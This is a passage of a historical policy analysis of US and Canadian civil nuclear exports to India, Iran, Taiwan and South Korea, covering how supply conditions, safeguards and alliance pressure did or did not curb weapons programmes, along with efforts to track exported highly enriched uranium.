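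Critics said the exemption gave India the main benefit of the NPT, nuclear trade, without the main obligation, to forgo nuclear weapons. They argued that importing uranium for civil reactors would leave more of India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs. They also disliked the message this sent to countries that had given up weapons to get nuclear trade, since India had now obtained it by waiting. Leventhal predicted that the deal would "surely embolden" Iran and North Korea.

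Leventhal's prediction is hard to believe as stated, because North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, two years before the exemption took effect, and both countries had much stronger motives than a precedent in India. The argument about uranium is better. Safeguards on the civil reactors can show that imported fuel stays in them, but not what India does with the domestic uranium it no longer needs there. The defenders' best point, that the alternative was no new inspections at all, does not resolve this problem.

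CIRUS was an embarrassment in the negotiations. Arms Control Wonk (2005), a specialist blog, described it as India's main source of weapons plutonium until Dhruva took over, despite the pledge to Canada. Putting it on the military list would have meant openly declaring that a reactor given for peaceful purposes had made plutonium for bombs. India instead closed it in 2010, after fifty years, which some Indians still resent. Lokmat Times' *Congress shut down CIRUS reactor in 2010 under US pressure* carries the accusation that the Congress party, then in government, gave up the reactor to please Washington.

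The agreement has so far done little for American reactor builders. India's 2010 liability law deterred foreign suppliers, who feared claims after an accident. India changed it in the SHANTI Act of 2025, which also opened the industry further to private firms. In July 2026, US Assistant Secretary of State S. Paul Kapur was still speaking of opportunities to explore, according to Deeksha Pandey's *US, India Expand Defence, Civil Nuclear Cooperation, Says Senior US Official* (2026). The American firm Westinghouse and France's EDF were in early talks with an Indian conglomerate that month, according to The Pioneer's *Naveen Jindal Group in nuclear talks with US, French firms* (2026). EDF's large reactors for India were still described as "proposed" that September.

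India has mostly been building its own reactors. In August 2026 it had 24 in operation, with a combined capacity of 8.78 gigawatts, and nine more under construction, according to official figures in IANS's *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity* (2026). The government wants 100 gigawatts by 2047 and has approved ten more heavy-water reactors of Indian design. In October World Nuclear News' *Multiple milestones for India's nuclear projects* (2026) reported site studies for two further 700-megawatt units in Gujarat.

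India has found foreign fuel easier to arrange than foreign reactors. In July 2026 India and Australia completed arrangements for long-term uranium exports under IAEA safeguards, according to IANS's *Pact with Australia paves way for India’s nuclear power projects* (2026). The Soviet Union had offered fuel for Tarapur, and Russia is now offering large power reactors and small modular ones.

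## Iran: exports that outlasted the friendly government

Iran's monarchy, which had accepted the conditions on American nuclear exports, fell in 1979, and a hostile government inherited its American reactor, laboratories and American-trained engineers. Iran later enriched uranium to near weapons grade, and by November 2026 inspectors had not been able to check that uranium for almost a year and a half. The centrifuges that made it came from a Pakistani smuggling network, but Iran's main public reason for first enriching to 20 percent was the small American reactor.

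### What the Shah received

Iran and the United States signed a civil nuclear agreement in March 1957. It provided for technical help, joint research and the lease of enriched uranium, according to *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities* (Nikou, 2010). The non-proliferation expert Mark Fitzpatrick told Wesolowsky (2015) that the motives were commercial as well as political, since Iran was considering a vast nuclear energy programme and would presumably have bought much of the equipment from American companies.

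The five-megawatt Tehran Research Reactor started up in 1967 using highly enriched uranium fuel. According to Jahanpour's *Chronology of Iran's Nuclear Programme, 1957-2007* (2007), the United States also sold Iran hot cells, shielded chambers in which workers handle radioactive material by remote control. Hot cells process isotopes that hospitals need, but a country can also use the cells to learn how to separate plutonium.

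Iran could not have made a bomb quickly from these exports. The agreements limited it to 6 kilograms of HEU, roughly a quarter of a significant quantity. The fuel contained little of the uranium-238 that turns into plutonium, so making plutonium would have required placing extra uranium in or near the core.

The legal terms were also much better than those for India's CIRUS reactor. The 1957 agreement, as amended in 1964, limited American supplies to peaceful purposes and set up safeguards, which the IAEA took over under the *Safeguards Transfer Agreement*. Iran then joined the NPT, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect on 15 May 1974, three days before India's nuclear test. Iran's duty to admit inspectors after the revolution therefore didn't depend on its relations with Washington.

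Iran also sent students to the West to train as nuclear scientists, some of them in a special programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Ali Akbar Salehi, who earned a doctorate in nuclear engineering at MIT in 1977, was running Iran's atomic energy organisation when the country began enriching uranium to 20 percent in 2010.

### Four years of argument over reprocessing

By 1974 the Shah wanted a large nuclear power industry, including eight American reactors. Defense Department officials noted that the planned plants would make Iran capable of producing hundreds of nuclear weapons. In a memorandum written almost five years before the revolution, State Department officials warned that if the Shah fell, "an aggressive successor to the Shah" might see nuclear weapons as all Iran still needed to dominate the region (National Security Archive, 2009).

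The Shah's intentions were unclear. When a journalist asked him in June 1974 whether Iran would have nuclear weapons, he reportedly answered "without any doubt, and sooner than one would think". His officials denied it. That August, CIA analysts wrote that they had "no doubt" Iran would develop nuclear weapons if other countries did, provided the Shah was still alive in the 1980s and Iran had the necessary facilities by then.

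The Ford administration tried to reduce the risk by controlling the used fuel. Its opening position in April 1975 was that Iran would need American approval to reprocess fuel from the United States, and that approval would be more likely if several countries shared the plant. The Shah complained that the Americans were asking for things "that the French or Germans would never dream of doing". West Germany's 1976 agreement with Iran supported his complaint, because it did not rule out reprocessing there.

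In August 1976 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger found a way for both sides to save face. Iran would keep a theoretical right to reprocess used fuel as a last resort, but the United States would have the option to buy the fuel back and would always use it. The records show that proliferation was the main obstacle in these talks, although Kissinger told *The Washington Post* in 2005 that he didn't think it had come up and called them a commercial transaction.

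Akbar Etemad, Iran's atomic energy chief, announced in February 1977 that Iran had given up the idea of a national reprocessing plant. Visiting scientists from Oak Ridge were not convinced. They saw plans for an unusually large laboratory complex at Isfahan, with equipment that could be a first step towards reprocessing, and concluded that the complex "bears watching". That May, the State Department put on hold an Iranian request for 20.2 kilograms of HEU for the Tehran reactor. Added to the 6 kilograms already allowed, this would have brought Iran close to one significant quantity.

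American and Iranian negotiators initialled a nuclear cooperation agreement on 11 July 1978, the first under the new Non-Proliferation Act. James Shea, who directed international programmes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, advised the commission in *Proposed Agreement for Cooperation with Iran* (1978) that the text met all the law's requirements. These included American consent rights over reprocessing and enrichment, and controls that would continue after the agreement ended.

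The right of return went further than the law required. The United States could reclaim its exports after a nuclear test or the end of safeguards, and also if Iran materially violated its safeguards agreement or broke the rules on storage, transfer, reprocessing or security. The United States would have to pay Iran their fair market value, minus shipping costs.

A change of government was not one of these triggers, and a buyer would hardly have agreed to make it one. A new government that complied with the terms could therefore lawfully have kept everything. The right would also have been hard to use, because nobody can remove a radioactive reactor core from a country whose government refuses to cooperate. The agreement's limit on stocks looks more useful in hindsight. Iran could hold only as much enriched uranium and plutonium from American supply as both sides agreed it needed, which would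 have left less for a hostile successor to seize.

A draft message to Congress quoted the two leaders on their "unshakeable alliance". The Shah left Iran six months after the agreement was initialled, and neither government ever signed it. The long dispute over reprocessing had therefore kept American power reactors out of revolutionary Iran, though perhaps it made less difference than it seems, because reactors take years to build. The German ones Iran had ordered at Bushehr were still unfinished when the Shah fell.

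### The reactor after the revolution

The United States stopped supplying fuel after the revolution, but Iran kept the reactor running on the fuel it already had. In 1990 the IAEA noted that the reactor was still using the original HEU, which by then limited it to running a few hours at a time.

Iran found another supplier in Argentina. In an agreement that took effect on 9 December 1988, reproduced in the IAEA's *Additional Supply Agreement* (1990), Argentina agreed to supply new fuel through the agency. The text registered with the United Nations specifies 115.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 19.9 percent, just below the HEU threshold. Argentine engineers converted the core to use it, and the fuel arrived in 1993. The American cutoff therefore reduced the reactor's operation for some years, and the replacement fuel was less useful for a bomb.

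Meanwhile, between 1988 and the early 1990s, Iranian scientists irradiated uranium in the reactor and separated a little plutonium from it at the Tehran research centre. Iran hid this work from the IAEA and admitted it only in 2003. The IAEA later put the amount of plutonium at roughly 100 milligrams, about 1/80,000 of a significant quantity. The experiments mattered because Iran's scientists gained skills from them and because Iran had broken its duty to report them. Comprehensive safeguards were in force throughout, but inspectors missed the work at a site they were visiting.

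### Centrifuges from the Khan network

The technology that brought Iran close to a bomb came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco, and he took centrifuge designs home for Pakistan's weapons programme. His associates later sold the designs abroad.

In 1987 Iranian officials bought centrifuge drawings and sample parts from the network. In the mid-1990s they bought a second set of drawings, components for about 500 centrifuges and the design of a more advanced model. Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, is based on the Pakistani P-1. The network also supplied a document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in bombs. Iran maintained that it had not asked for the document.

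Iran tested its first centrifuges in secret and began building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the plant in August 2002. A supplier's consent right could not have stopped this work, because the Khan network attached no conditions and Iran enriched uranium that the United States had not supplied.

The American exports helped Iran's enrichment programme a little. Iran did some of its early centrifuge testing at the Tehran research centre, which had grown up around the American reactor, and the Shah's training programme had given the country a body of nuclear engineers. But reactor engineering courses do not cover how to build a centrifuge, and Iran still had to buy the designs. Without any American help, Iran would probably have started more slowly but still been able to enrich uranium once it had found the same sellers.

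### Research reactor fuel as a reason to enrich

By 2009 the Argentine fuel was running out, and Iran asked the IAEA for help finding more. The reactor makes isotopes for cancer patients, so the request was awkward to refuse. That October the United States, Russia and France proposed a swap. Iran would send out 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, most of its stock. Russia would enrich it to just under 20 percent, and France would make it into about 120 kilograms of reactor fuel. Iran could keep making isotopes, and for perhaps a year it would have too little enriched uranium left for a bomb.

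Iranian negotiators accepted the idea, but politicians in Tehran attacked it. The government asked to hand over the uranium only when the fuel arrived, citing suppliers that had let it down. The United States had stopped deliveries, German builders had abandoned Bushehr, and France had withheld enriched uranium produced at a plant in which the Shah had invested. But Iran's terms would have kept the uranium in the country for the year or so it took to make the fuel, and the other side wanted it out before then.

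In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent itself, saying the reactor needed it. In May, Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Turkey. By then this was only about half of Iran's stock, and Iran intended to keep enriching to 20 percent. The United States rejected the deal, and the UN Security Council imposed new sanctions in June.

President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said in 2011 that Iran would stop enriching to 20 percent if it could buy fuel at that level, but nobody tested the offer. A sale would at least have removed Iran's excuse for enriching to 20 percent. But Iran had built Natanz in secret long before the fuel ran low, so it clearly wanted enrichment for other reasons too.

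The excuse was useful because enriching uranium to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. An old research reactor thus let Iran present that work as a medical need. This was probably the largest American contribution to Iran's enrichment programme, and no one in Washington could have foreseen it in 1957.

### The 2015 deal and the way to 60 percent

On 14 July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States and five other powers. In return for sanctions relief, it agreed to cap enrichment at 3.67 percent and its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms for 15 years, to run fewer centrifuges and to apply the Additional Protocol. It could import fuel for the Tehran reactor, so fueling that reactor was no longer a reason to enrich to 20 percent.

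This time the change of government was in Washington. President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits. Iran began exceeding those limits in 2019 and resumed enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol that February and began enriching to 60 percent in April.

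The reactor's fuel needs could not explain the size of this programme. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by June 2025 Iran had 184.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 20 percent, more than one and a half times the Argentine delivery that had supplied the reactor since 1993. It also had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, far above the level the reactor uses. Going from 60 to 90 percent means removing only about 4 more of every 1,000 atoms in the original natural uranium. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the 60 percent stock would be enough for ten weapons by an IAEA measure, if Iran enriched it further.

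### What inspectors can verify after the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They also stopped inspections, and the IAEA withdrew its staff by the end of the month.

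Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency by law in July 2025. It agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but cancelled them on 20 November after the agency's board passed another resolution. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a wider war. In March, satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant.

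A 14-point memorandum in June set out principles for ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead. But Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. By November the talks were deadlocked, and in the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, which Russia had finished building.

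Bushehr is the easiest part of the programme to check and the least worrying. Elsewhere, the IAEA cannot verify how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is or whether enrichment has stopped. It has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so even before the war it could not count the centrifuges made there. The figure of 440.9 kilograms is an estimate for 13 June 2025, though inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. The agency and Western governments believe most of this uranium survived.

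Satellite images fill only a little of the gap. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, but the images cannot show what the vehicles carried. The agency also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

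The 2025 strikes did not damage the Tehran Research Reactor, but inspectors have no access to it either, so they cannot tell whether anyone is using its hot cells for reprocessing. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the strikes did not affect, so bomb damage is not the only obstacle to inspection.

Iran argues that it cannot admit inspectors while it is under threat. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, it objected that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's board, would learn what inspectors found and could use the information to choose targets. The fear is understandable after two rounds of attacks, but the safeguards agreement gives Iran no right to suspend inspections, and keeping inspectors out makes it easier to hide material.

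The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also caused inspectors to lose track of uranium they had been measuring until days before. Even if Iran reopened the sites, a shortfall would be hard to interpret, because some of the missing uranium could be buried under rubble and some could have been trucked away.

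## Taiwan and South Korea: where dependence on US supply stopped weapons work

Taiwan and South Korea each took steps towards a nuclear bomb in the 1970s, and the United States got both to stop. Both wanted American reactors and fuel to generate electricity, so American officials could threaten to withhold them. But both also relied on the United States for their defence, which makes it hard to tell how much the threats to withhold nuclear supplies achieved.

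### Taiwan's copy of the Indian reactor

Canada supplied Taiwan with a 40-megawatt research reactor, the same model as India's CIRUS. It was at the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research (INER) and could make about as much plutonium as CIRUS, roughly 12 kilograms a year.

The CIA studied Taiwan's nuclear intentions in November 1972, nine months after President Nixon's visit to Beijing. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007), a collection of declassified documents, shows that analysts noted doubts in Taipei about how long American support would last. They concluded that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test a bomb, but doubted that it would do so because it would not lightly risk its security relationship with the United States.

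In October 1973 American officials learned that Taiwan had been talking to Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. A visiting American team warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk, and the foreign minister replied that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea. Three years later, American embassies reported new negotiations over such a plant. Rudolph Rometsch, who ran the IAEA's safeguards division, also found signs at INER of possible secret reprocessing.

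In September 1976 the United States demanded that "no reprocessing take place on Taiwan". Premier Chiang Ching-kuo agreed, and his cabinet publicly renounced nuclear weapons and reprocessing technology. The agreement was supposed to end the programme for good, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016), but within four months the State Department learned that Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER) was in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing.

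American experts visited Taiwan in January 1977. When they explained that the United States was getting stricter about certain kinds of research, INER's leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes", according to the embassy's cable. The Americans were worried about INER's "hot laboratory", which could produce small quantities of plutonium. Soon afterwards, someone who was probably an IAEA inspector told an American official that safeguards did not cover an exit port in the reactor's fuel pond. Inspectors had found no diversion. They blamed the gap in safeguards on Taiwan's lack of cooperation.

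On 26 March the State Department told Ambassador Leonard Unger to make much broader demands. Taiwan had to suspend the reactor, send all its plutonium to the United States and end fuel-cycle work involving weapons-usable material. It also had to put every present and future nuclear facility under its nuclear agreement with the United States, which would extend American terms to a reactor supplied by Canada. It had to avoid anything found, in consultation with the Americans, to be useful for developing a nuclear explosive, so Taiwan, unlike India, could not decide alone what counted as peaceful.

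Chiang gave way in April. Taiwan ended a reprocessing deal, closed the hot laboratory and stopped the reactor, while all but a few INER officials believed the reactor was down for routine maintenance. Unger thought the government was making an honest but reluctant effort. Victor Cheng, a senior Taiwanese atomic energy official, was in Washington to discuss the licence for Taiwan Power's first nuclear power reactor, and Unger urged Washington to treat him as well as it could to strengthen the moderates.

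In the summer of 1978 another American team found signs of a possible secret enrichment programme at a research institute with military links. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to Chiang, by then president, who complained to Unger that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". But within a week Chiang assured Vance that his government was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production.

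### What happened after the defence treaty

The United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in January 1979, and its defence treaty with Taiwan was due to expire. A senior Taiwanese official argued at a defence symposium, against significant opposition, that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer".

Taiwan was also renegotiating its nuclear agreement, partly because of limits on how much reactor fuel the United States could supply. The planned agreement included a confidential assurance that Taiwan considered itself bound by the NPT and by its secret understandings with the United States from 1976 to 1978. American experts visited INER in May 1979 and found its staff "highly cooperative". When West German firms wanted to join Taiwanese reactor projects in 1980, American officials proposed extending Taiwan's assurances to the German equipment.

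Despite these controls, Taiwan again began building a secret facility to separate plutonium in the late 1980s. INER's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, passed intelligence to the CIA and defected in January 1988, as Cheung describes in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. American officials visited INER soon afterwards and found a hot cell facility that had not yet separated any plutonium.

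The Reagan administration insisted that Taiwan dismantle the hot cells, shut down the research reactor and sign another promise not to work on nuclear weapons. By late March Taiwan had stopped construction and shut the reactor, according to press reports summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

American officials also tried to remove material that a later programme could use. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*, they had demanded the return of US-supplied separated plutonium and sought permission to ship the reactor's used fuel to the United States. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* lists June 1988 State Department documents about transferring heavy water from Taiwan to the United States.

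### South Korea's plan to buy the parts of a bomb programme

President Park Chung-hee of South Korea started a secret nuclear weapons program, Project 890, in the early 1970s. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) cites research that traces the decision largely to Nixon's withdrawal of 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. Park feared that the United States would abandon South Korea if wider American interests required it.

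South Korea planned to import the most important equipment. It would buy heavy-water power reactors and a CIRUS-type research reactor from Canada, and plutonium-extraction technology from the French company Saint-Gobain, according to Yong-Sup Han's *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (2020).

In November 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger received a report that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977. American intelligence thought South Korea could have a weapon by 1980 if it violated safeguards, though according to a study two months later it might take up to ten years.

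Canada was already using its exports as leverage. Its diplomats were reluctant to sell the research reactor after India's 1974 nuclear test, and they made ratification of the NPT a condition of selling a power reactor. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975 but still planned to buy the French plant, which the treaty allowed.

South Korean officials described the plant as a small training facility. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll told their ambassador that a year of uninterrupted operation could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, or two and a half significant quantities. The ambassador conceded that this was "devastating". Another South Korean official offered to open the plant to American inspectors, but the State Department's Myron Kratzer replied that the problem was having a "plutonium facility physically present" in the country.

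Kratzer's reply identifies a limit of safeguards. Inspectors might have noticed if Park diverted plutonium, but they could not have taken it away from him. In November 1975, two of Kissinger's advisers, Habib and Lord (1975), worried in *Korean Reprocessing* that if South Korea abandoned its treaty obligations, the plant could make enough plutonium for several bombs a year.

### How the French purchase ended

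American officials started by interpreting the existing nuclear agreement as giving the United States a veto over reprocessing used fuel from American reactors. South Korea accepted this interpretation in 1975. Canada was insisting on a similar veto over fuel from the reactor it was selling. Together, these vetoes would have left the French plant with little fuel it could lawfully process.

That summer, Ambassador Richard Sneider asked South Korea to cancel the purchase. He could threaten the financing for Kori II, the country's second American-built power reactor. According to a memo published by the National Security Archive, a House subcommittee chairman had told the Export-Import Bank that it should probably not proceed with $249 million in credits unless South Korea gave up the plant. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, the White House aides Lodal and Elliott wrote that other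 peaceful nuclear assistance was also at risk.

South Korea refused in September and again later in the autumn. Its scientists had trained in the United States and told American diplomats they would prefer to work with Americans, but they wanted a laboratory like the French one. The government also complained that Japan was buying a much larger reprocessing plant from France. Sneider answered that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the demilitarised zone along the border with North Korea. Lodal and Elliott expected North Korea to press its allies for the same capability if South Korea built a plant.

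Habib and Lord suspected that South Korea was partly bluffing. They recommended increasing the pressure, with Canadian and French help, without breaching the fuel contracts for the Kori reactors or threatening the security relationship. Kissinger approved stronger opposition on 2 December. In the talks that followed, Sneider made clear that the wider political and security partnership was also at stake.

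By then South Korea wanted "concrete information" about the nuclear help it would get if it cancelled its purchase of the French plant, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). The United States was willing to send experts, but only after the cancellation. Canada would sell its reactor only if South Korea assured it that it would not build the plant, and the two governments signed an agreement in January 1976. South Korea gave up the French purchase that month.

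France made this easier. Bertrand Goldschmidt, its representative on the IAEA's board, had told the Americans that there was little money in selling reprocessing plants and that France would accept cancellation if Saint-Gobain got its termination costs back.

### Nuclear supply or military protection?

The table lists the main levers in the order the United States and Canada used them. "Both" means the declassified record does not tie the demand to one penalty.

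| Date | Lever | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| **South Korea** | | |
| Early 1975 | Canada makes NPT ratification a condition of its reactor sale | Nuclear supply |
| Spring and summer 1975 | Vetoes over reprocessing used fuel | Nuclear supply |
| From summer 1975 | Threats to the Kori II credits and other nuclear help | Nuclear supply |
| December 1975 | Warning about the wider partnership | Military protection |
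| December 1975 to January 1976 | American offer of nuclear help after cancellation; Canada holds back its reactor | Nuclear supply |
| **Taiwan** | | |
| November 1973 | Warning that nuclear cooperation is at risk | Nuclear supply |
| September 1976 | Demand to end reprocessing work | Both |
| From January 1977 | Regular visits by American experts | Mainly military protection |
| March 1977 | Demand to stop the reactor and accept American terms everywhere | Both |
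| 1978 to 1980 | Possible export cutoff under the 1978 Act; assurances tied to a new fuel agreement | Nuclear supply |
| 1988 | Demand to close the hot cells and the reactor | Both |

US protection may have mattered more than nuclear supply, even though supply appears most often. South Korea held out for months while the reactor credits were at risk, then gave in within weeks of the warning about the wider partnership. Park had wanted a bomb because he feared losing American protection, so he had good reason to take that warning more seriously than the loss of a loan. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* reports that the United States threatened to break the alliance over South Korea's nuclear ambitions, especially after 1975. Burr attributes American influence in Taiwan, including the ability to send in inspection teams, to the United States' role as "strategic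 protector", which it did not have in India.

These are good reasons to think that the alliance was necessary. But threatening to withdraw protection is risky, because carrying out the threat would give the ally a stronger reason to build a bomb. Burr reports that the White House aides already doubted that stopping the French deal would remove South Korea's basic motive. Congress, by contrast, could refuse a reactor loan without making South Korea any less safe from the North.

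The timing in Seoul also fits more than one explanation, since Canada was withholding its reactor in the same weeks. Kwanghoon Han's study *The Failed Plan* criticizes earlier research for not fully explaining how American policies worked. Some scholars discussed in *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* accept that the alliance shaped the decision, but think Park was already willing to give up the programme and delayed to negotiate compensation. If they are right, the offer of nuclear help was part of the compensation he accepted.

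Taiwan provides better evidence that supply mattered, because it renewed its promises while its defence treaty was ending and it needed more reactor fuel. But Taiwan also still wanted American arms and goodwill, so fuel may not have been the only reason. Cooperation also helped the United States monitor the programme. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the United States kept track of Taiwanese scientists by working with them on permitted nuclear research. Even so, it took an informant to expose the facility in 1988.

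The Taiwanese and South Korean cases support the claim that supply pressure can help stop a weapons programme when the buyer also needs the seller's protection and other sellers cooperate. Because both countries relied on the US militarily, their cases do not show what dependence on nuclear supply can do without an alliance. India's Tarapur power station is closer to a test of that. The fuel cutoff there failed, but India had another supplier and its weapons programme did not need the fuel. Statistical comparisons across more countries may help separate the effects of supply dependence and military alliance.

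### South Korea's request to enrich and reprocess

Taiwan and South Korea now have very different terms. Taiwan's current nuclear agreement with the United States bars enrichment and reprocessing, a condition known as the gold standard. Taiwan's agreement and the one with the United Arab Emirates are the only two of 26 American agreements that meet it, according to Menton (2026) in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*.

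South Korea never accepted a permanent ban. When it negotiated its 2015 agreement, it asked for advance American consent to enrichment and reprocessing but did not get it (Ellen Kim, *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*, 2026). South Korea now builds and exports reactors, which gives it a commercial reason to want its own fuel supply.

In a joint statement in November 2025, the United States backed a path towards civilian enrichment and reprocessing for South Korea, along with South Korean nuclear-powered submarines. The statement also included tariff concessions and $350 billion in South Korean investment in the United States. According to *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026), these commitments do not legally depend on one another but have become linked in practice.

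Formal talks on carrying out the agreements opened in Seoul on 2 June 2026 (Park Ji-won, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, 2026). The talks then effectively stalled, and South Korea's National Security Office has acknowledged that delays in the investment projects held up the security discussions. In September the American ambassador discussed the agreements with a South Korean vice foreign minister, and revision of the 123 agreement was still under negotiation, according to The Korea Times' *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements* (2026).

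South Korea's bargaining position has improved since 1975, when it needed American credits to build a reactor, because the United States now wants South Korean money and engineering. In October an American official called Korean companies' participation in nuclear expansion "almost mandatory" (Park Ji-won, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*, 2026). The official also said the United States had invested about $3 billion in enrichment capacity to supply reactors at home and abroad. If that capacity provides reliable fuel, South Korea will have a weaker commercial case for enriching its own uranium.

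South Korea still complains of unequal treatment. In July 2026 the United States signed an agreement that could allow enrichment in Saudi Arabia. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued that this strengthened South Korea's case. Park's officials had made a similar argument by pointing to Japan. The United States can give reasons for treating each buyer differently, but every exception makes it harder to refuse later requests.

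South Korea's national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, arrived in Washington on 8 December 2026 to seek progress on enrichment, reprocessing and submarines. He told reporters that there had been "little progress" on these issues over the past year (The Korea Times, *Nat'l security adviser seeks fresh momentum on key security issues*, 2026). The United States supports a process but has not yet given South Korea the advance consent it has sought for more than a decade. Ji expects the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections to complicate matters further, and Congress would have to review a revised agreement.

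## Exported bomb-grade fuel: finding it and getting it back

Taiwan and South Korea were among 35 recipients of American highly enriched uranium (HEU) for research reactors. Many of the others never tried to build a bomb, but their uranium was still a risk, because thieves could steal it or a later government could misuse it. The United States has spent decades trying to find this fuel, check that its owners guard it properly and bring it home, with little help from the original export agreements.

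### Why research reactors used bomb material

Research reactors produce neutrons, which scientists use to test materials, study their structure and make medical isotopes. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), a study for Congress, explains that highly enriched uranium (HEU) fits a lot of uranium-235 into a small core, which lets the core produce an intense stream of neutrons. The high concentration of uranium-235 also makes HEU suitable for a crude bomb.

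The AEC at first planned to export mostly uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent. But in the 1960s reactor owners wanted more power, which required more uranium-235 in the core. Engineers could have developed denser fuel, but it was easier to keep the existing design and enrich the uranium to 90 percent or more. Soon most research reactors with aluminium-based fuel ran on HEU, including many that did not need it.

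According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Current Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium Exports* (2014), the United States exported about 22,600 kilograms of HEU for research and test reactors between 1957 and 2012. At 90 percent enrichment, that would contain about 800 significant quantities. More than half left the country from 1965 to 1971. Most of the total went to France, Germany and Canada, but Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also received some, as did Iran for its Tehran reactor. These figures exclude HEU for experimental power reactors, so total exports were higher.

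### Two attempts to account for the uranium

The US government records nuclear shipments in a database called the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System. A 1982 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found the database incomplete and inaccurate (*Obstacles To U.S. Ability To Control And Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad*).

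One problem was that most records showed only the first country a shipment reached. A French factory might turn American uranium into fuel for a reactor elsewhere in Europe. The used fuel might then go back to France for reprocessing. The recovered uranium might end up in a third country, mixed with British or Russian material, while the American record still listed only France.

In 1992 Congress gave the NRC 90 days to report where the exported HEU was and what had happened to it. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) reconstructed the results from documents behind the NRC's report. The NRC had estimated from American records how much HEU each foreign holder should have, and had asked the holders for their own figures. The two figures matched in 22 cases and differed in six. In eight more cases the holder did not answer in time.

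The NRC verified the location of 1,160 kilograms of uranium out of an estimated 17,500, or less than 7 percent. The 22 matches covered so little uranium that most were probably small holdings. Much of the rest was in Europe, and the NRC was not sure that Euratom would take part in a fuller comparison. The NRC expected that work to take several more months, but officials told GAO that nobody had issued an update.

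This does not mean that 93 percent of the uranium was missing. The NRC has found no evidence that anyone stole or diverted exported HEU, and no country has reported losing any. But a government that doesn't know how much uranium should be at a site would struggle to notice a theft, so the lack of reported losses is only moderately reassuring.

The NRC did better in 2014, when Congress asked again, this time only about fuel and isotope targets for research reactors. It had more time, and it could draw on export licences and the Energy Department's own records as well as the database. Its estimates account for all but 7 percent of the exports:

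| What happened to the HEU | Approximate kilograms |
|---|---|
| Came back to the United States | 7,700 |
| Still abroad, in 20 countries | 6,100 |
| Diluted to low-enriched uranium | more than 4,300 |
| Consumed in reactors | at least 2,400 |
| Ended up in dilute waste | 500 |
| Records do not match | 1,600 |

The unmatched 1,600 kilograms would be about 58 significant quantities at 90 percent enrichment. Much of the gap could be an accounting problem, since foreign plants did not have to tell the United States how much uranium they lost in processing or burned in their reactors.

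### Why the United States could not inspect for itself

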